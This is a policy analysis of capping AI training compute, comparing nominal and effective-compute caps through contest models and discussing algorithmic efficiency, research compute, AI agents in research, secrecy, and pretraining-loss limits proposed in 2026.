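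This conclusion needs some adjustment before it applies to the efficiency multiplier. Nine of the 36 innovations do the same mathematics faster, and they needed negligible operations because researchers can check that the answer is the same without training a full model. Most methods of this kind, such as FlashAttention, don't raise the multiplier. If all nine are among the half that survive the GPT-2 limit, only about a third of the other 27 survive it.

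The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether a method still helps in large models. The catalogue also excludes post-training methods and whatever closed labs have kept secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. Barnett suggests that they might also turn to ideas that take less compute to develop and are more useful for small models. If so, the cap would encourage the kind of algorithmic progress that weakens it most.

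The compute needed to develop an algorithmic innovation is also growing quickly. Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the number of operations used rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval: 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware used rose 2.14-fold a year. Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips alone can't explain the increase.

If the trends continue, the median 2028 innovation among those that need a significant number of operations will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress by then. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues also sets its ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, but for a single training run. Barnett's figure covers all the experiments in a paper, so a company could keep every run within the ceiling and still do the research.

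### Whether labs with little compute can out-invent rich ones

Barnett's evidence suggests that a small lab can make important discoveries, but it doesn't show that small labs make them faster than large ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers this question for labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined.

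Small labs may find better algorithms because they have talented researchers and strong reasons to take risks. A company whose training run is many times larger loses many times more if an unusual method fails, so it may keep to proven methods. DeepSeek, working with less compute, developed more efficient forms of attention and reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that labs with more compute probably make algorithmic advances faster. Leading labs use most of their compute for experiments, on a scale that small labs can't afford, and some methods give their largest gains only at large scale. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, were the first to develop modern Transformer-based language models,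 scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI sees this as suggestive, though it concedes that they may not have needed so much compute.

Small labs can also copy large labs' methods. A group of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months from limited public information. Their version scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But large labs read small labs' papers too, and researchers move in both directions. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying helps small labs enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute. It thinks distillation matters more, and guesses that it could cut the compute a small lab needs severalfold, though not tenfold.

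Epoch AI was asking about competition without a cap. Under a nominal cap, the leaders would lose much of their advantage in training-run size but keep their better-funded researchers and larger experiments. In the example's terms, compute-rich labs seem to have both cheaper operations and cheaper research, so a cap would narrow their lead only if their advantage in operations is larger than their advantage in research.

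That is probably true of a leading American company and a small Chinese one, since a tenfold gap in compute is hard to match in talent. But if two leading companies have similar access to chips, the one ahead is more likely to owe its lead to research, and a cap would tend to increase that lead.

### Experiments that a cap on training runs leaves free

Most proposals cap individual training runs, which account for a small part of the compute that companies use to develop models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI and two Chinese companies, using earlier estimates for OpenAI and share-offering documents for the Chinese companies.

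| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations than of spending.

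A developer can expand its research without making the final training run larger. GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that OpenAI's total compute budget, which also covers serving customers, is about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times the 2025 figure.

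A cap on single runs could make this research compute more valuable. Companies need large experiments because small ones can mislead. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, on methods that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Under a cap, a method has to work only at the largest permitted scale, and a rich company could test many methods at that scale. Suppose a company has 10^27 FLOP of research compute and would have used 10^26 of it on its final run. If the law limits runs to 10^24 FLOP, the remaining 9 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough for 900 runs at that limit.

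The company could also train the same kind of model repeatedly and release the best one. Suppose luck produces a fourfold gap in efficiency between runs at the 90th and 10th percentiles. The best of ten runs would then typically be about 2.3 times as efficient as an ordinary one, enough to offset a rival's twofold advantage in methods. If a nominal cap doesn't count discarded runs, a rich developer can therefore use extra chips to get a better model.

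Davidson (2026), however, raises the possibility in *Updates from METR report* that much algorithmic progress comes from methods that emerge only at new scales. If so, progress could be much slower when training runs can't grow. A cap would then make research less productive for everyone, no matter how many experiments it allowed.

### AI agents as researchers

Companies increasingly use AI agents to do algorithm research. The agents run on chips, but a cap on training runs doesn't count the compute they use either.

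METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used internal data to examine their effect on research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check these findings.

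METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants used one of two Anthropic models, assigned at random, to speed up a fine-tuning script. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A developer with exclusive use of a better model could therefore get considerably more from the same researchers. However, the task was to reduce running time, and a faster script may use fewer chip hours without using fewer operations.

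Agents seem less useful for deciding what to study. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest tests of public models. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers with equally good agents may therefore still differ because of human judgment about which ideas to pursue.

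How far agents can replace experiments is disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. Labour includes both people and agents. Doubling progress without more R&D compute would take 3.5 times as much labour. A July note from METR (2026) gives nearly the same figure, which is its author's guess. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to increase its R&D compute as its researchers became more productive. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, compared with the 80 per cent he takes from METR's report, and he sees this as a reason to restrict R&D compute.

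The equation also shows how cheaper compute can make research cheaper. Suppose a rival pays four times as much as the strong developer for compute, both in training and in experiments, but pays the same for equally good labour. Its research then costs 4^0.45, or 1.87, times as much. If the multiplier rises in proportion to research, 100 units of effective compute cost the strong developer 20 and the rival 54.6 without a cap. With a cap of 5 on training operations, they cost 25 and 57.3, so the ratio falls from 2.7 to 2.3. Even the strictest cap could not bring the ratio below 1.87, because the strong developer would still pay less for experiments.

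This probably describes a contest between compute-rich and compute-poor developers better than either of the simpler cases. A cap on training runs removes only part of the advantage of having more chips, because developers can still use them for research. The growing use of agents could increase that remaining advantage. Epoch AI expects that leading companies will be able to run more of the best models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

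A cap on research compute would affect this advantage, but its effect on progress depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Tadepalli's equation implies that cutting R&D compute to a tenth would slow progress to about 35 per cent of its previous rate, and that a developer would need 6.6 times as much labour to make up the loss. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that compute and labour are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but strong complements once the model allows for the growing size of frontier experiments. In the second case, extra labour achieves almost nothing without more compute. Davidson thinks Anthropic's recent speed-up rules out the strictest version of that view, but still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

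Such a cap would also have to cover the compute that runs the agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this as a separate input from experiment compute and training compute. If a regulator limited only experiment compute, a developer could run more agents to choose and design its experiments more carefully. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore count the compute used for experiments, data generation, training and the internal use of models for any of these toward a single total.

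## Who gains as algorithms improve under a fixed cap

Suppose a government sets a nominal or an effective cap at 40 and leaves it there for several years while training methods improve. Who benefits depends on which developers get the improvements. Some improvements reach every developer at about the same time, some stay with the company that found them, and others spread slowly from the leader to its followers.

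### Improvements that reach everyone

If both developers in the running example triple their multipliers, from 2 and 1 to 6 and 3, the efficiency ratio k is still 2. Under a nominal cap, neither has a reason to change how many operations it uses, because both developers' operations have become more productive by the same factor. The odds and payoffs stay the same, but every model has three times as much effective compute.

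Under an effective cap, the models stay the same and the developers save money instead.

| All-pay auction, k = 2 | Nominal cap of 40, before | Nominal cap of 40, after | Effective cap of 40, before | Effective cap of 40, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient developer wins | 96% | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| Average effective compute of the best model | 32.5 | 97.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Total spending | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
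| Efficient developer's payoff | 80 | 80 | 30 | 43.3 |
| Less efficient developer's payoff | 0 | 0 | 10 | 36.7 |

Under the effective cap, the less efficient developer saves twice as much as its rival, because it was spending twice as much to reach the limit. The same pattern holds in the lottery contest. With an effective cap of 15, the more efficient developer's payoff rises from 42.5 to 47.5, and the less efficient developer's rises from 35 to 45. With a nominal cap of 15, their payoffs stay at 51.7 and 18.3.

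The prize is fixed at 100 in these figures. If better models were worth more to customers, shared progress would also increase the prize under a nominal cap, and the efficient developer would get most of the gain.

An effective cap also becomes stricter as methods improve, even if the number in the law stays the same. A cap of 80 has little effect on the original race because it is more than half of the 100 effective units that the less efficient developer is willing to pay for. If efficiency triples every year, that developer will be willing to pay for more than 160 units after about five months, which makes the cap less than half of that amount. Both developers then train at the cap every time, and total spending jumps from 50 to 75. Spending falls back below 50 after about another four and a half months of progress. A cap that doesn't raise spending when a regulator chooses it could therefore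 raise spending a few months later.

A government could also let the effective cap rise on a schedule. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, uses the term "speed limit" for a rule that allows only so much progress at a time. Such a rule keeps the odds even only if algorithms improve fast enough to make the rising limit affordable. Suppose the cap starts at 40 and grows fourfold a year while efficiency grows threefold. The less efficient developer's cost of reaching the cap then rises by a third each year, from 40 to more than 50 in about nine months. After that it would sometimes stay out, and its rival would again win three races in four. (Cheaper chips would postpone this.)

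### How long a lead lasts

Under a nominal cap, the follower can eventually train any model that the leader can train today. To find out when, suppose both developers train at the cap, X, and both multipliers grow by a factor of g each year. If the follower's multiplier is 1 today, the leader's effective compute is now k × X. The follower's will be g^t × X after t years. The two are equal when g^t = k, which gives the leader's lead in time:

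t = ln k / ln g

If one developer is twice as efficient as the other (k = 2) and both triple their algorithmic efficiency each year (g = 3), the lead is 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. Without a cap, if both also increased their compute fourfold a year, their effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. The lead would then be ln 2 / ln 12, or 0.28 years, which is less than half as long as under the cap.

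| Yearly growth in efficiency | Lead under a nominal cap | Lead if compute also grows fourfold a year | How many times longer under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 18.4 months | 4.5 months | 4.1 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.3 months | 1.6 |

(All three rows assume k = 2, and the growth rates cover most of the range of published estimates.)

The lead lasts longer because the cap slows every developer's progress. With threefold growth in efficiency, even the leader needs 2.3 times as long to reach a given level of capability as it would without the cap. The cap makes the most difference when algorithms improve slowly, since growth in compute would otherwise have accounted for most of the catching up.

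The formula describes what developers can train, but in the all-pay auction a lone leader would often train a smaller model than it could, so its visible lead might be shorter. Under an effective cap, the leader has no lead in time once the follower can afford to reach the limit.

The yearly growth rate, g, is also unlikely to stay constant. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on the same text from the company's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. Extra compute also lowers loss, so these figures don't measure g. But if g rose from 3 to 9, the lead from a twofold advantage would halve to 3.8 months. A cap that slowed algorithm research would lengthen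 the lead.

### Improvements that one developer keeps

Suppose the leader alone finds a method that raises its multiplier from 2 to 4. Its payoff rises from 80 to 90 under a nominal cap of 40, and from 30 to 40 under an effective cap of 40.

The gain is 10 in both cases because the leader needs 40 effective units under either rule, and the new method halves their cost from 20 to 10. Under the nominal cap, 40 units are enough to beat the best model its rival may train, and under the effective cap, 40 is the legal maximum. Without a cap, the same discovery would be worth 25, because the leader would have to be ready to match 100 units. Either cap therefore gives a secure leader less reason to extend its lead.

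A follower's position differs because it may be able to overtake its rival. The table shows the follower's payoff in the all-pay auction after it raises its multiplier from 1 while its rival's stays at 2.

| Follower's new multiplier | Payoff with no cap | Payoff, nominal cap of 40 | Payoff, effective cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no improvement) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 23.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
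| 2.1 | 4.8 | 61.9 | 31.0 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 73.3 | 36.7 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 40 |

Raising its algorithmic efficiency from 1 to 4 is worth 80 to the follower under the nominal cap but only 30 under the effective-compute cap. The follower gains most of the 80 when it overtakes the leader. At an efficiency of 1.5, it still can't win against a rival that trains at the limit, so it makes no profit. At 2.1, it is only 5 per cent more efficient than the old leader, but the nominal cap stops the old leader from using more operations to make up the difference.

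The effective cap holds both developers to the same 40 units however efficient they become. The follower gains 30 only because its costs fall from 40 to 10, and its rival's payoff stays at 30. Under the nominal cap, the old leader's payoff falls from 80 to 0.

The two caps should therefore encourage different kinds of research. Suppose a follower can choose between a safe project that is certain to raise its multiplier to 1.9 and a risky project with a one-in-four chance of raising it to 4. Under the nominal cap, the safe project is worthless and the risky one has an expected payoff of 20. Under the effective cap, the safe project gives 28.9 and the risky one 17.5. Under a nominal cap, a new method is also worth more to a leader than the 10 it would gain directly, because the method might keep a rival from overtaking it.

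These results depend heavily on a small lead being decisive. In the lottery contest with caps of 15, overtaking is worth 11.3 under the effective cap and 33.3 under the nominal cap. It is also worth 33.3 with no cap, so the nominal cap adds nothing to the reward. There is also no jump where the developers are equal. Luck in training would similarly smooth out the jump in the auction.

### Access and performance under a cap

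*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance each year.

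Together, these effects explain how capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their lead. In Pilz and colleagues' example, a large investor reaches a new capability first. After more improvements, a medium-sized company reaches it, and eventually an individual can too. But by then the same improvements have taken the large investor further ahead.

In a model where developers buy operations and use algorithms to turn them into performance, a nominal cap stops large investors from using more operations. Cheaper chips therefore improve performance only for developers below the cap, while better algorithms improve it for all developers.

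Suppose a large investor can afford 100 units of operations and a small company can afford 10. Both start with a multiplier of 1 and spend the same amount every year. Chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, roughly the trend Pilz and colleagues cite, and algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Effective compute (large investor / small company) | No cap | Nominal cap of 40 | Effective cap of 40 |
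|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 / 10 | 40 / 10 | 40 / 10 |
| After two years | 1,800 / 180 | 360 / 180 | 40 / 40 |
| After four years | 32,400 / 3,240 | 3,240 / 3,240 | 40 / 40 |

Without a cap, the large company stays ten times ahead. In practice it would probably pull further away, because the biggest companies have increased their spending much faster than others. Under the nominal cap, its advantage shrinks from fourfold to nothing in four years, because cheaper chips help only the small company. The access effect remains in full, as does the part of the performance effect that comes from algorithms.

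Under the effective cap, only the access effect remains. The small company reaches the limit in a little under a year, and no permitted model gets any better. The cap creates a legal ceiling on performance, similar to the natural ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe for some tasks. Software could recognise handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so leaders had little room to improve and others could catch up.

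However, developers with equally good models may not have equal sales. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders may keep their position near a ceiling because they have already built AI into products that customers don't want to leave. In the contest, this would amount to the established developer winning ties, which would remove most of the levelling effect.

The two effects also matter for safety. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover dangerous capabilities first, and hope they will use their better models to build defences before the capabilities spread. Under a nominal cap that every serious developer can afford to reach, the company with the best algorithms would discover new dangers first, and it may not be the richest. With k = 2 and g = 3, it would have about seven and a half months before its rival could train an equally capable model.

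An effective-compute cap should prevent capabilities above the limit from appearing, as long as everyone obeys it. But as algorithms improve, capabilities below the limit will take fewer FLOP to reach, and defenders won't have better models than attackers. Defenders may still be able to run more copies. Whether that is enough depends on the danger, and Pilz and colleagues think biotechnology in particular may favour attackers.

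### Secrecy, staff moves and theft

The efficiency ratio k depends on how good the leader's methods are and how well it keeps them secret. Suppose a follower invents nothing and gets each of the leader's methods L years late. Then k = g^L, where g is the factor by which the leader's efficiency grows each year. A six-month delay gives a ratio of 1.7 if efficiency grows threefold a year and 3.2 if it grows tenfold. If both train at the nominal cap, faster progress would widen the gap in effective compute, but the leader would still be six months ahead, because ln k / ln g = L.

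Secrecy has probably lengthened this delay. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought that by then new methods spread mainly when employees changed companies. Companies still guard this kind of information. Anthropic, for example, told METR that it redacted METR's report on AI research at the company to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

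A rival that knew both a model's loss and the number of operations used to train it could also estimate the developer's efficiency multiplier, though neither figure is enough alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, although he acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer idea of the company's position. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they allocate their compute.

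The contest can be used to calculate the value of secrecy. The next table gives the developers' payoffs in the all-pay auction before and after the follower obtains the leader's methods, which raises the follower's multiplier from 1 to 2.

| Rule | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Nominal cap of 40 | 80 → 10 | 0 → 10 |
| Effective cap of 40 | 30 → 30 | 10 → 30 |

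Under the nominal cap, the leader loses 70 from a leak but the follower gains only 10, since the two then compete on equal terms. Under the effective cap, the leader loses nothing and the follower saves 20. An effective cap should therefore make companies more willing to publish their training methods. The incentive would be weaker in practice, because the same methods may help with things the cap doesn't cover, and a company might expect the cap to end.

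The type of cap also affects which developer hires a researcher. Suppose a researcher has an idea that would raise either developer's multiplier to 4. Under the nominal cap, the leader's payoff is 90 if it hires the researcher and 0 if its rival does, so it would pay up to 90. The follower would pay up to 80, so the leader can outbid it, and the idea stays with the developer that already has the best methods. Under the effective cap, the idea is worth 10 to the leader and 30 to the follower, so we should expect the researcher to move to the follower.

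A thief might take the trained model instead of the methods. This requires no training operations, so neither cap would count it. Under a nominal cap of 40, the leader may train a model with 80 effective units, which the follower can't legally match, so stealing it could be very valuable. Under an effective cap of 40, the follower may train an equally capable model itself, so theft saves it at most 40 units of training compute. Methods remain worth stealing under an effective cap, especially for someone who intends to ignore it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that discoveries a company makes but can't yet use could still leak and speed up others.

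These channels also matter when a cap covers only the leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, and worse algorithms and models to steal. If a follower depends entirely on such sources, it stops improving soon after the leader does and never overtakes it. If the follower does all its own research and the leader's algorithms stand still, with k = 2 and g = 3 it catches up in seven and a half months and then pulls ahead. China is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

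Lifland and colleagues also propose a rule that would reduce k directly. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 per cent, to safety work and publish nearly all the code and results. This is meant to discourage companies from using that compute to improve capabilities, since competitors could read about any improvement.

### Which developers would favour which cap

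The payoffs suggest what each kind of developer would prefer if it cared only about its own profit. The table includes the earlier example, in which a rich developer with a multiplier of 1 values the prize at 300 and a poorer rival with a multiplier of 2 values it at 100.

| Developer (all-pay auction) | No cap | Nominal cap of 40 | Effective cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient, equally rich | 50 | 80 | 30 |
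| Less efficient, equally rich | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Less efficient but richer | 100 | 0 | 110 |
| More efficient but poorer | 0 | 80 | 30 |

The more efficient developer prefers the nominal cap, whether or not it is richer, while the less efficient developer prefers the effective cap. The choice matters most to a rich company with mediocre algorithms, which loses everything under a nominal cap but does slightly better under this effective cap than with no cap. These preferences could change quickly, because a less efficient developer that expects to become the more efficient one soon would want the nominal cap in force by then.

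In the 2026 debate about "pacing" AI, OpenAI has come closest to proposing an effective-compute cap. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. These would limit how good a model is instead of how many operations went into it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, again with loss as a possible measure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they argued for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They also said that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real disadvantage to competitors.

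The contest supports their point about shared rules. If only the efficient developer promises not to exceed 40 effective units, its rival can always go slightly higher, and the efficient developer's payoff falls from 50 to 0. If the limit applies to both, the efficient developer's payoff is 30.

Anthropic's position is more mixed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but he objects to using loss alone as a limit, partly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

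Suppose two developers both reach a limit on pretraining loss, but one gets 50 per cent more out of reinforcement learning. That developer can always end up with the better model, just as the more efficient developer can under a nominal cap. A limit on loss therefore removes an advantage in pretraining but protects one in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Dario Amodei supports a different kind of limit, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. It is one of his principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

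Others favour limits on inputs. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift more of its compute from research to serving customers. Dean and Larsen propose capping the share of its compute that a company may use to improve capabilities, for example at 15 per cent. Like a nominal cap, this limits compute, but each company's ceiling rises with its total compute. A company with ten times as much compute as its rival could still do ten times as much research and training. A rich but inefficient developer would therefore much prefer this to an equal nominal cap.

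The model predicts that the developers with the best algorithms will prefer a nominal cap, which counts only operations. This is hard to check against the debate because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic has the higher multiplier. The model's payoffs also leave out the harm from accidents, which both companies give as a reason for limits. A developer that gave enough weight to that harm could support an effective-compute cap even if it reduced its profits. Some arguments for measuring results instead of operations don't depend on who gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR who considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, since greater efficiency seems to explain much of the recent acceleration in AI research.

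Between countries, the choice of cap may depend mainly on how much compute each has. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. A cap on the share of compute used for research would preserve that ratio. An equal nominal cap on training runs would remove the compute advantage from any run that reaches the cap, though American companies could still use their extra chips for experiments and for serving customers. An equal effective cap would let both sides train equally capable models, and if American methods turned out to be less efficient, American companies could more easily supply the extra operations needed.

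## Ways to write a cap on effective compute

In the running example, a regulator can write an effective-compute cap in one line because it knows the multipliers are 2 and 1. A real regulator doesn't know them, so it has to limit something it can measure. The table compares seven designs by whether they would remove the gap between developers or only slow everyone down.

| Design | Does it remove the gap? | What the regulator has to measure |
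|---|---|---|
| Operations weighted by an audited multiplier | Yes, if the multipliers are right | Each developer's operations and efficiency |
| Nominal ceiling that falls as average efficiency rises | No | Operations, and average efficiency across the field |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Only the gap in pretraining | Each model's loss on a shared text |
| Limit on a capability index | Mostly | Scores of finished models |
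| Limits on algorithm research | No, they freeze it | What researchers and their experiments do |
| Ceiling on the share of compute spent on capabilities research | No | All of a company's compute, and its purpose |
| Tradable FLOP permits | No, they tend to widen it | Operations and permit holdings |

### Operations weighted by an audited multiplier

The most literal design caps each developer at E / a operations, where E is the effective-compute cap and a is the developer's algorithmic efficiency as measured by an auditor. With E = 40, the efficient developer (a = 2) may use 20 units of operations and its rival (a = 1) may use 40. If the auditor's measurements are right, the two can train equally good models.

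But a developer's allowance rises as its measured multiplier falls, so both have a reason to look less efficient than they are. They could keep their best methods out of the audit or tune the test run badly. Suppose that each developer can get a measurement 10 per cent below the truth, which raises its real limit from 40 to 44.4 effective units. The payoffs in the all-pay auction, with the efficient developer's first, are then:

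| | Less efficient developer is honest | Less efficient developer understates |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient developer is honest | 30 and 10 | 0 and 60 |
| Efficient developer understates | 80 and 0 | 27.8 and 5.6 |

Each developer gains by understating, whatever the other does. If only one understates, it can always outbid the honest developer, which then makes no profit. If both understate, they tie again at a higher limit, and both are worse off than if they had been honest.

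In the lottery contest, the efficient developer has a much weaker incentive to understate. With E = 15, its payoff rises only from 42.5 to 44.3 if it alone understates by 10 per cent.

An auditor can also make honest mistakes, because a multiplier measured on large models may not hold for the smaller ones that a cap allows. Suppose the auditor measures the efficient developer's multiplier as 4, but it is really 2 under the cap. The developer may then use 10 units of operations, which amount to 20 effective units, while its rival can reach 40. The mistake reverses the gap instead of removing it, and the less efficient developer wins the auction 99 per cent of the time.

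### A nominal ceiling that falls as methods improve

A regulator could avoid auditing individual developers by estimating how fast methods improve across the field and lowering a nominal ceiling at the same rate. If both multipliers triple, from 2 and 1 to 6 and 3, a ceiling of 40 units of operations falls to 13.3. The efficient developer can still reach 80 effective units and its rival 40, so permitted models stop improving, but k is still 2.

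In the all-pay auction, the race even becomes slightly more one-sided. The efficient developer's chance of winning rises from 96 to 99.6 per cent and its payoff from 80 to 93.3, because a winning run costs it a third of what it did before. In the lottery, it still wins two-thirds of races.

The adjustment can also hurt a developer whose own efficiency hasn't changed. If the leader alone doubles its multiplier from 2 to 4, average efficiency rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and the ceiling falls from 40 to 24. The leader can then reach 96 effective units instead of 80, while its rival can reach only 24 instead of 40.

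A single company has little influence over the average when there are many developers, so this rule is harder to game than one based on individual audits. But nobody knows the average well. A ceiling of 40 should fall to about 16 after two years if growth is 1.57-fold a year, the low estimate from controlled experiments, but to 0.4 if growth is tenfold a year.

Even the starting level is easy to get wrong. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outsiders had assumed much more, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP might have looked strict to them, but it would have allowed most of these models.

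### Pretraining loss as a measure of effective compute

A limit on pretraining loss doesn't require knowing a or x. In the earlier example with made-up loss curves, the old method needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.7, and the new one needs 1.8 × 10^22. If the old method is the reference, both models have an effective compute of 10^23 FLOP. An effective-compute cap at that level is therefore equivalent to banning models with a loss below 2.7.

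To measure loss, a tester gives the model a text that it hasn't seen. Before each token, which is a word or part of a word, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the rest of the calculation: take the probability that the model gave to each correct token, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. This average is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50 per cent. (The typical value here is a geometric mean.)

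OpenAI has tracked this figure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, the company has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76.

In November 2026, Pachocki published these measurements and proposed using them to set limits. Developers would agree not to cross a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim,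 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He thinks the necessary advances could come as soon as 2027.

A regulator could also enforce a loss limit during training, because developers can check loss as they go. A limit on the abilities of finished models gives less warning.

### The acceleration of 2026

The loss of OpenAI's models barely improved between 2023 and late 2025, except in GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found in METR's analysis that it has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the new rate of 0.156 a year, compared with 2.7 years at the old rate of 0.022.

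The size of the acceleration depends on how one fits the trend. METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text and changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came well before the bend in February 2026, so it can't easily explain it.

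If the acceleration is real, AI may have started to speed up pretraining research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and Greg Brockman described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then used computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation but isn't sure it is true.

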